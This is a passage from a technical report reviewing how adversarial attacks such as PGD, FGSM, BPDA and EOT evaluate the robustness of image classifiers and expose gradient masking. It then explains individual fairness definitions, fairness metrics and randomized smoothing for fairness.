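Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST against projected gradient descent attacks, using 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3. They then tested the network against increasingly strong attacks.

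| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

All these figures are upper limits on the same network's true robust accuracy. The last one took 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. Extra steps may help partly because they let pixels move farther. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the permitted interval can be up to 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end of such an interval cannot reach the other.

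The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 8/255 and compared three ways of training the same large network, including one that used FGSM attacks and one that used seven-step PGD attacks.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

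The network trained on FGSM examples would look almost perfect to an evaluator who used only FGSM. It classifies FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can learn to recognise without becoming robust. They add that at smaller ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, so training on FGSM examples is then reasonable.

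PGD training produced real resistance to PGD but lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points. On the training images, the MNIST network and the large CIFAR-10 network both reached 100% accuracy under attack. The 45.8% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images therefore reflects poor generalisation to new images more than failure to fit the training set. This report uses these 2017 results as evidence about the attack, not as a measure of current defences.

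Network size also affected the results of PGD training. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training.

### Can PGD stand in for every gradient attack?

The accuracy figures show that the network withstands PGD. Mądry and colleagues wanted to conclude more, namely that it withstands every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They conjectured that no such attack would find significantly better maxima than PGD does. Their argument has three premises:

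- PGD reaches similar losses from different random starts.
- If rare, much higher peaks exist, other gradient methods will also struggle to find them.
- Practical attackers rely on gradients.

To test whether different starts lead to similar losses, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising, once on a normally trained network and once on an adversarially trained one. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, so the loss surface around these images has many separate peaks of similar height.

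This is a thorough search of very few images. If a share p of the starting points led to a much higher peak, 100,000 runs would all miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which is 5% when p is 0.00003. A much higher peak reached from more than about three in 100,000 starting points is therefore unlikely for these images, but one reached from fewer could easily have been missed. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher peaks may exist, and the exact error rates computed by Tjeng and colleagues show that PGD misses some adversarial examples.

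Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether the network misclassifies the image. On the MNIST network, increasing the number of 100-step runs from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%, a difference of about 250 of the 10,000 test images. If an image is close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss is enough to change the predicted label.

The premise about rare peaks extends the results from PGD to methods nobody had tried. Mądry and colleagues support it by noting that the trained networks also resisted several other attacks, and by comparing it with cryptography, which protects messages only against attackers with limited computing power. But a cryptographic assumption covers every efficient algorithm, whereas theirs covers only algorithms that follow gradients. An attacker who can easily query a network has no reason to use only those algorithms.

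### Later attacks on the MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues invited others to test the conjecture. Their public *MNIST challenge* (2017) offered a second network, with the same design and training but different random initial weights, and kept a leaderboard of attacks at ε = 0.3. PGD with 100 steps reduced accuracy to 92.52% from one starting point and 89.62% from 50. The best attack, submitted nearly four years later in August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, so the network misclassified 162 more digits out of 10,000 than it did under PGD from 50 starting points. Another entry reached 88.13% by giving PGD better starting points.

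*Square Attack* (2019) came within a quarter of a percentage point of the best result without using gradients. It alters randomly chosen square patches of the image and observes how the network's scores change. After 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, it left the network with 88.25% accuracy. Such different attacks reaching almost the same figure makes it more likely that few adversarial examples remain to be found. PGD with many restarts gave a good estimate of this network's robustness under this limit.

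The same kind of network gives very different results under a Euclidean limit. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the released network with changes of Euclidean norm up to 1.5. The iterative gradient attack left an accuracy of 88%. The Boundary Attack, which sees only the label the network chooses, left 37%. *Square Attack* covers larger changes and shows how much the result depends on the number of PGD runs:

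| Euclidean limit | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

Here some starts lead to better attacks than others, and PGD remains far behind even with 100 starts. In an early version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues described the network as having "quite good accuracy" even at a Euclidean limit of 4.5. They withdrew this claim in a later revision, saying that PGD had significantly overestimated the network's robustness.

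They suspect that the network's first layer masks the gradient. Adversarial training had left only three of its 32 filters in use, each acting as a threshold that outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. If a black pixel stays below the threshold after rising by 0.3, no change within the max-norm limit can affect the output through it, so the network's robustness under that limit is real. But the gradient for that pixel is also zero, which causes gradient masking under a Euclidean limit of 1.5, where an attacker can turn two pixels fully from black to white but PGD receives no signal that doing so would help.

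The organisers of the challenge chose the max-norm limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, relaxed it and found adversarial digits with large changes to some pixels but little visible distortion overall.

The premise that other gradient methods will miss what PGD misses also holds up poorly under Euclidean limits. Croce and Hein built an attack called FAB, which uses gradients to estimate the decision boundary and moves towards its nearest part. It depends on the gradient's direction but not its length. Across six networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 restarts for each attack, PGD left an average robust accuracy of 44.9% under Euclidean limits and FAB left 35.6%. They identify an MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method as a failure case for PGD. Under max-norm limits the averages were almost equal, at 46.1%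 and 45.5%, and on a subset of ImageNet PGD did slightly better. So the conjecture is roughly right on average for max-norm limits, although in one case PGD's accuracy estimate was still 10.7 points higher than the best attack's.

Even under a max-norm limit, PGD restarts reach similar losses only on some networks. *Square Attack* reports results for an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large output scores. At ε = 0.3, the network's accuracy was 70.6% after one run of PGD, 5.0% after 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% after a single run of the paper's own attack, which doesn't use gradients. That attack is now part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, so standard evaluations no longer test only gradient-based attacks.

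## Why gradient attacks fail

A gradient attack can fail because of gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish masking that arises during training from masking that follows from a defence's design because it includes a step that breaks the gradient. They call the second kind obfuscated gradients.

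### Steps without a usable derivative

Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so one step with a derivative of zero makes the whole product zero. Suppose the loan model rounds each feature to the nearest tenth before it computes the score. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the input gradient is (0, 0) and FGSM leaves the applicant at (0.2, 0.4). But for this applicant, rounding only cancels changes smaller than 0.05, so the model still rejects the loan at (0.1, 0.5), where each feature has changed by 0.1.

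Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards, including the rounding, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function that gives similar values when it computes the gradient. The simplest choice here returns its input unchanged, so its derivative is 1. The input gradient is then (−1.35, 0.45) again, and FGSM finds (0.1, 0.5). BPDA uses the smooth function only in the backward pass because, when Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack became much weaker or stopped working.

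Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers had built their own attack for this encoding, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA, which replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp when computing gradients, reduced it to 0%. For a version that added adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training alone.

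### Randomness

Some defences change the input or the network at random each time they classify an image. The attacker may know how the defence generates these changes, but not which ones it will apply next.

Suppose the slope of the loss for one pixel is 5 in half the samples and −3 in the other half. The average slope is 1, so the attacker should make the pixel brighter, but a single sampled gradient has the wrong sign half the time. The average of 25 samples has the wrong sign about 11% of the time, and the average of 100 samples about 0.6%.

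This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Athalye and colleagues applied it to a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros. The defence's designers had attacked a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had said that attacking many more patterns was computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an image counted as misclassified only if the network got it wrong in all ten random trials. Attacks on Bayesian neural networks also need to average over the sampled networks, and some published tests of these networks contained errors.

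### Very long computations

Some defences clean up an image by running a network repeatedly before classifying the result. If each of 200 steps halves the derivative, together they multiply it by about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny value would work in exact arithmetic, but the computer stores zero because the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If each step doubles the derivative instead, the result becomes too large to store.

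An attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through a defence's long computation by changing variables. Suppose the defence replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. If the generator turns a list of numbers z into an image h(z), the attacker can search over z instead of pixels. A perfect replacement step would leave h(z) unchanged, so the attacker only needs the gradient through the generator and the classifier.

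### Confident networks

In the loan model, the input gradient is −(1 − p) times the weights, where p is the probability of the correct answer. As the model becomes more confident in that answer, 1 − p shrinks and the loss flattens out, which is called saturation. The gradient's signs stay the same until the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked an oval on a ballot paper. For one image, ResNet-20 gave "marked" a score of 49.2 and "blank" a score of −48.6. The probability of "blank" was then about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which rounded to zero in their 32-bit calculation. The predicted probabilities were therefore exactly (1, 0), the same as the correct answer. Backpropagation multiplies the difference between the two into every later step, and because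 that difference was (0, 0), the gradient was zero. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

Mahmood and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on clearly blank and clearly filled ovals. On all 1,000 test images, the gradient was zero at the first step of PGD. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the network kept 100% accuracy even at ε = 255/255, where the attacker can turn any image into any other.

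They then replaced the loss with the difference between the two scores, which does not flatten out as the network becomes confident. Accuracy was now 92.1% at ε = 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255, so this network did resist small changes. Another ResNet-20, which they had also trained on ambiguous marks, did not resist them, since its accuracy at ε = 16/255 was 64.7% with the usual loss but 0% with the new one.

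None of these networks had a defence, and Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report masking in such networks. An auditor can therefore encounter masking even if nobody has tried to make the model hard to attack.

### Local peaks

An attack can also fail when the gradient is correct. In the earlier example with one bend, the slope at the starting point is accurate but leads away from the only adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between the peaks that PGD had found, and it was lower in the middle than at the ends. An attack that always moves uphill cannot cross such a dip, so it stays on the first peak it reaches.

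### Networks that learn to defeat FGSM

Training on FGSM examples can unintentionally cause gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way resisted FGSM but not PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already seen something similar on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They mostly used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At ε = 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, the trained network had 73.9% accuracy under this one-step attack, but only 1.5% when the attack took many small steps. An ordinary network had 0.7% under the same iterative attack, so the training gave almost no protection against it.

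When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with plain FGSM, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones (88.7% at ε = 8, compared with 76.6%). They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and they think the network learned to recognise the simple pattern the step produces. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that did not need the correct label, so they recommend using the network's predicted label instead.

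However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in attacks that do not use the correct labels. Over part of the range of ε, the gradients at the clean and attacked images were slightly negatively correlated, and a step along the gradient lowered the loss, so the attack made the images easier to classify without a leaked label.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why training on FGSM examples can make FGSM fail without making the network robust. The network can achieve a low loss on these examples by becoming robust, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each training image that FGSM produces weak examples. The training objective rewards both outcomes equally.

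They tested the ImageNet network from Kurakin and colleagues, which misclassifies 22.0% of clean images, with several attacks at ε = 16/256:

| Attack on the network trained with one-step examples | Error |
|---|---|
| One step, using its own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of another network | 36.3% |
| Two steps, using its own gradients | 58.3% |
| A random step of ε/2, then one gradient step of ε/2 | 64.8% |

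The random step moves the image out of the sharply curved region before the attack computes a gradient. This worked better than taking the first step along the network's own gradient, which means that the gradient near the original image was less useful than a random direction. Adversarial examples made with this network were also less effective against other, undefended networks. This supports the idea that training had weakened the attack rather than strengthened the network.

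### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD during FGSM training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) followed a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the training data, its accuracy under PGD collapsed while its accuracy under FGSM jumped.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this collapse catastrophic overfitting and found that small details of the training attack determine whether it happens. They tested each network with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

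| Training attack on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unchanged image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, one step of ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, one step of 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, one step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse in robustness. Wong and colleagues also checked that training with a random start can give real robustness. For a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, accuracy was 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% under exact verification, so the attack could have missed little.

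A random start may only delay the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), it came after about 30 passes through the data without a random start and about 180 with one. Wong and colleagues suggest checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping when it drops. Stopping early only partly helped the first network in the table, which reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD and 71.14% on clean images.

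Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Wong and colleagues point out that FGSM from the unchanged image moves each pixel by either 0 or ε, so the network never trains on changes in between. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) cites earlier work which found that the loss suddenly becomes much less linear, making FGSM ineffective, though this describes the collapse more than it explains it. *ZeroGrad* (2021) instead attributes the collapse to tiny, fragile gradient entries. A slight change in the weights can flip the sign of such an entry, and because FGSM ignores the entry's size, the flip shifts the pixel by 2ε.

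### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the model, but none provided a certificate. Of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken and one, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. Their attacks stayed within the perturbation limits set by each defence's designers. Where a defence also used adversarial training, the table shows results without it.

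| Defence | Data | What the defence does | Main obstacle for the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Turns each pixel into ones and zeros | No usable derivative | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | No usable derivative, randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbours | No usable derivative | 5% |
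| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Switches off neurons at random | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Changes the image's size and position | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | Long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Replaces the image with a generator's output | Long computation | 55% |

Some of the original evaluations had looked convincing, with the best input transformations keeping more than 60% accuracy under attack and PixelDefend keeping 46%. The evaluation of stochastic activation pruning had used only attacks with a single gradient step.

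Against Defense-GAN, a change of variables produced adversarial examples that a perfect clean-up step would have left alone, but the defence's search for the closest generated picture is imprecise and altered them. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of the images, leaving Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy. This remaining robustness therefore comes from the imprecise search, and a better attack might remove it.

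The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in either. They could not reduce the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' method below the level claimed for it. The accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training was only about 16% at ε = 0.015.

Athalye and colleagues succeeded with adaptive attacks, each designed for a specific defence. The papers show that reviewers at a leading conference had accepted failed attacks as evidence of robustness, but nine papers from one year are not enough to tell how common masking is today.

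### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues used these cases to list five signs that an attack is not working properly. In each, an attacker does no better with more information, more freedom or a better method.

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack can correct its course after every step, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local peak.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. For the thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples made on another network left 67% accuracy, compared with 80% for the designers' white-box attack.
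3. An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success. Such an attacker could turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can give one square several different labels.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
5. A larger ε does not lead to more successful attacks. Every change allowed under a small ε is also allowed under a larger one.

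The ballot classifiers show two of these signs. One ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy with no effective limit on the change. For the other, accuracy under the usual loss rose from 16.8% at ε = 4/255 to 64.7% at ε = 16/255, which is impossible for an attack that finds the worst allowed change.

### When a network passes all five tests

Any of these signs is good evidence that the attack has missed something. Their absence proves much less, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test.

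Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and adjusts the amount of noise during training. The defence had shown none of the five signs in its original evaluation. Popovic and colleagues added the noise to an adversarially trained image classifier and tested it at ε = 4/255. Accuracy under ordinary PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When PGD averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the apparent gain of almost ten points became a loss of more than six. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks they report.

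This argument has a gap because the five tests and the averaging experiments concern different networks. Popovic and colleagues cite the original evaluation for the tests, then train their own networks. Their result still makes sense, because noise can weaken a gradient without making it useless. PGD may then beat FGSM and succeed more often as ε grows, but miss many adversarial examples. They recommend adding EOT to the tests and warn that even this may not catch every case.

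*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another problem that the usual tests do not detect. An attack's loss may combine the score of the correct class with the score of a wrong one, and the gradient of one part can dominate the other and push the attack in a poor direction. Attacking the parts separately lowered the measured robustness of six of 17 adversarially trained defences by more than two percentage points, compared with the best existing single attack.

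Newer diagnostics examine the gradient itself. *DRIFT* (2025) measures its size and then compares the slope it predicts in a random direction v with the slope obtained by moving the input a small distance η each way:

(J(x + ηv) − J(x − ηv)) / 2η

The defence proposed in that paper had gradients that were neither tiny nor huge, and the two slopes nearly agreed, which *DRIFT* takes as a sign that there is no masking. This check can catch zero gradients and many calculation errors, but not a correct gradient that leads the attack to the wrong place. In the example with one bend, both slopes at the starting point are exactly 1, yet FGSM fails. Large gradients don't guarantee that an attack will work either, since the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues examined had larger gradients on average than an undefended one.

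*Keep It Real* (2025) includes a control experiment that replaces the gradient with random noise to test whether the gradient helps the attack. The defence compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. On one such model, the replacement made little difference to the attack, so the gradient had been providing almost no useful information. This can happen even when the gradient is nonzero and correctly calculated. A gradient that works better than random noise may still be far from good enough, as with the noisy networks of Popovic and colleagues.

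Some researchers still rule out gradient masking because its warning signs are missing. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, does so partly because white-box attacks had a strong effect, while adversarial examples made on other networks had almost none. It leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes the handling of gradient masking as "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers both deterministic and random models. Its recent cases include defences that clean images with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many steps. In these cases, the software had calculated the gradients incorrectly.

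## Individual fairness as a property of pairs of people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. To make this precise, they use two distances. The first, d(x, y), measures how different two people are for the decision at hand. The second, D, measures how differently the model M treats them. M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, and for a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". The requirement is

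D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Under a Lipschitz condition, the outcomes for two people can differ by no more than the distance between them. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the distance measure leaves out wealth, so they are only 0.01 apart. If the model gives them admission scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the difference of 0.2 is 20 times what the condition allows.

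### The ε-δ form

*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) defines individual fairness with two thresholds. A model is ε-δ individually fair if any two people within distance ε of each other get scores that differ by at most δ.

The Lipschitz condition allows less difference in treatment the closer two people are, and none at distance zero. The ε-δ condition allows the same difference, δ, for every pair within distance ε and places no direct limit on pairs further apart. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, Fleisher's model fails the ε-δ condition. With δ = 0.25, those two applicants pass, and so would two applicants at distance zero whose scores differed by the same amount. The Lipschitz condition is equivalent to ε-δ fairness with δ = ε for every ε.

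In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) call the ε-δ form a slight variation on Dwork's condition. They note that because the form is flexible, an evaluator has to check how the result depends on ε and δ.

John and colleagues require a classifier to give similar people the same label. If every feature can vary a little, this requirement has the decision-boundary problem described earlier. Comparing scores instead of labels avoids that problem.

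### Group fairness

Group fairness compares averages across groups. One version, statistical parity, requires each outcome to be equally common in every group. An example adapted from Dwork and colleagues shows how a model can satisfy individual fairness but violate group fairness, or the reverse. A lender has 1,000 customers, 100 in a minority group and 900 in the majority. Each group has 90 customers with low credit, so 10 customers in the minority and 810 in the majority have high credit. The distance between two customers depends only on their creditworthiness, so customers with low credit are all close to one another and far from those with high credit.

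Suppose the lender offers a better loan to everyone with high credit and nobody else. Similar customers get the same offer, so the policy is individually fair, but the offer reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. If the lender also offers the loan to 80 of the minority customers with low credit, it reaches 90% of both groups. Statistical parity now holds, but 90 majority customers with low credit do not get the offer that very similar people received.

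Dwork and colleagues prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap between groups that their condition permits equals the earthmover distance between the groups. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move to match the distribution of the other. If customers with high and low credit are 1 apart, and customers with similar credit are 0 apart, then 80% of the minority would have to move a distance of 1. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.8, which equals the gap between 10% and 90%.

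Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that conflicts between the two come from unstated moral and empirical assumptions rather than from opposing principles. For example, if the minority's low credit reflects past discrimination, one could argue that the measure of distance between people is itself wrong. Dwork and colleagues consider adjusting the measure so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other.

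### The attribute-flip test

A simpler test changes only a person's sex or race and compares the two decisions. John and colleagues show that this test is a special case of their definition, which gives each feature its own threshold for how far two similar people can differ. The test sets the threshold to zero for ordinary features and removes it for the sensitive one.

The flip test only compares people whose other features are identical, so a model that never receives the sensitive feature passes automatically. But that model can still discriminate through other features, such as postcodes that correlate with ethnicity, which Dwork and colleagues call redundant encodings. The test also misses a model that treats a man and a woman very differently when their incomes differ by one dollar. Counterfactual fairness addresses the first problem by also changing the other features to what they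 would have been if the sensitive one had been different, which requires a causal model.

### Fairness metrics

The distance between people is called a fairness metric, written d_fair. It is usually a pseudometric, because two different people can be at distance zero.

A weighted norm is the simplest kind:

d_fair(x′, x″) = (θ₁|x′₁ − x″₁|ᵖ + … + θₙ|x′ₙ − x″ₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The sensitive feature gets weight zero, so changing it doesn't affect the distance. Features that correlate with it can get small weights, so that differences in them add little to the distance. For example, with p = 2, the weights might be 1 for income, 0.25 for a neighbourhood score and 0 for sex. If a man and a woman differ by 0.03 in income and 0.08 in neighbourhood score, their distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

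A weighted norm treats each feature separately. The Mahalanobis distance also takes combinations of features into account:

d_fair(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″))

Suppose a minority tends to have lower incomes and lower neighbourhood scores. If one person is higher than another on both features, the difference may mostly reflect group membership, so it should count for little. With the matrix S = [13, −12; −12, 13], two people are 0.085 apart if one is higher by 0.06 on both features. They are 0.42 apart if one has the higher income and the other the higher neighbourhood score, again by 0.06 each.

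On a graph of income against neighbourhood score, the people within ε = 0.1 of a given person lie inside a narrow, tilted ellipse centred on that person. It extends 0.1 along the diagonal where both features rise together, but only 0.02 at right angles to it. With a weighted Euclidean norm, the ellipse's axes would be parallel to the axes of the graph.

Benussi and colleagues put this matrix, S, in the formula, while *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Doherty, Wicker and colleagues, 2023) uses its inverse, S⁻¹. Using a matrix from one paper in the other's formula can make the test meaningless. In the example, the ellipse would extend 0.5 instead of 0.02 in one direction, and the two people at distance 0.42 would appear to be 0.017 apart. The inverse form also can't give a feature exactly zero weight, because a matrix that does so has no inverse.

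A third option is to pass each person's features through a learned function, called an embedding, and measure the distance between the results. Benussi and colleagues note that this is more flexible but harder to interpret.

### Learning a metric

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) points out that experts may know which people deserve similar treatment but find it hard to express this as a formula. Many researchers therefore learn the metric from examples, by choosing a general form, such as a weighted norm, and fitting its weights to human judgements. If people judge two applicants to be similar, the fitted metric should give little weight to the differences between them. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) uses human judgements about predictions of reoffending to test several algorithms for learning the metric.

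Because nobody can judge every pair, Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a human "arbiter" only about distances from a few representative people. Suppose the arbiter places Ann 0.30 and Ben 0.35 from the same representative. By the triangle inequality, Ann and Ben must be at least 0.05 apart, so a model whose scores for them differ by no more than 0.05 meets the Lipschitz condition for this pair, whatever their exact distance. This test can be far too strict, however, because two very different people may be equally far from the representative.

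### How fairness differs from robustness

*fAux* (2022), a paper on fairness testing, points out that individual fairness and robustness have almost the same mathematical form. Both require that a limited change in the input cause only a limited change in the output. But a fairness test differs from an ordinary robustness test in several ways.

Unlike local robustness, individual fairness lets both inputs vary. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) therefore calls fairness a hyperproperty, meaning that a violation consists of a pair of inputs and cannot be found by checking inputs one at a time.

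Testing individual fairness also requires no correct labels, because the test compares the model's scores for two people with each other. An auditor can therefore use invented applicants for whom nobody knows the right decision. A model can be wrong about both people and still treat them alike, or be right about both and treat them unequally, for example by giving two creditworthy applicants scores of 0.55 and 0.95.

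Image tests use a small norm as a proxy for a change that a human would consider harmless, whereas a fairness metric encodes a moral judgement about which differences should matter. The metric may therefore allow a very visible change, such as a different sex, while forbidding a small change in income.

Finally, fairness covers all possible inputs. Let δ* be the largest score difference between any two people within fairness distance ε:

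δ* = max over x′ of [ max over x″ with d_fair(x′, x″) ≤ ε of |f(x′) − f(x″)| ]

The model is ε-δ fair exactly when δ* ≤ δ. Finding the inner maximum is the inner problem, and finding the outer maximum is the outer problem. Doherty and colleagues try to solve the inner problem with versions of FGSM and PGD adapted to the metric.

The toy loan model shows why the outer problem matters. Two applicants are similar here if neither feature differs by more than 0.1. An applicant with features (2, 1) has an approval probability of 0.993, and no similar applicant's probability differs from that by more than 0.004. An applicant with features (0.2, 0.4) has a probability of 0.55, while a similar applicant with features (0.1, 0.5) has a probability of 0.45. This difference of 0.10 is δ*. Testing only the first applicant would correctly find the largest difference for that applicant but underestimate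 δ* by a factor of about 30.

### Transferring a robustness method

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, adapt randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, to individual fairness. The smoothed model adds random noise to a person's features many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy, and outputs the share of copies that get each answer. Similar people have overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the smoothed model gives them similar outputs.

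The original method guarantees robustness up to a distance that varies by input. Yeom and Fredrikson instead choose the noise so that Dwork's condition holds for every pair. For a two-class model and a weighted Euclidean metric, they add Gaussian noise with variance 1/(2πθᵢ) to feature i. Features with small weights get more noise, which makes the output less sensitive to them.

This guarantee holds for exact averages. When the averages are estimated from 100,000 noisy copies per person, the probability that a given pair exceeds its limit by more than 0.01 is at most 0.00018. The guarantee also covers only the output probabilities, so two similar people can get opposite answers when those probabilities are turned into yes-or-no decisions.

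Yeom and Fredrikson tested smoothed networks on four datasets. With Gaussian noise, the smoothed networks were about as accurate as logistic regression or more accurate. The clearest gain was in detecting epileptic seizures, where an ordinary network had 96.6% accuracy and logistic regression 82.2%. Under two of the three types of metric, smoothing lowered that network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On the other three datasets, which concern income, reoffending and involvement in shootings, the ordinary network and logistic regression were within 1.5 points of each other, so these datasets are a weaker test of whether smoothing preserves the advantages of a complex model.

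The metric is based on the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same data. Features that predict the outcome well tend to get large weights, so people who differ in them count as dissimilar. This helps accuracy, but a feature can be predictive because of past discrimination.

### Does the metric already contain the answer?

Every model is individually fair under some metric. Yeom and Fredrikson prove this by defining the distance between two people as the difference between the model's outputs for them. In another example, from Räz's *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022), the data identify each person uniquely and the distance between any two people is 1, so every model whose outputs differ by at most 1 satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

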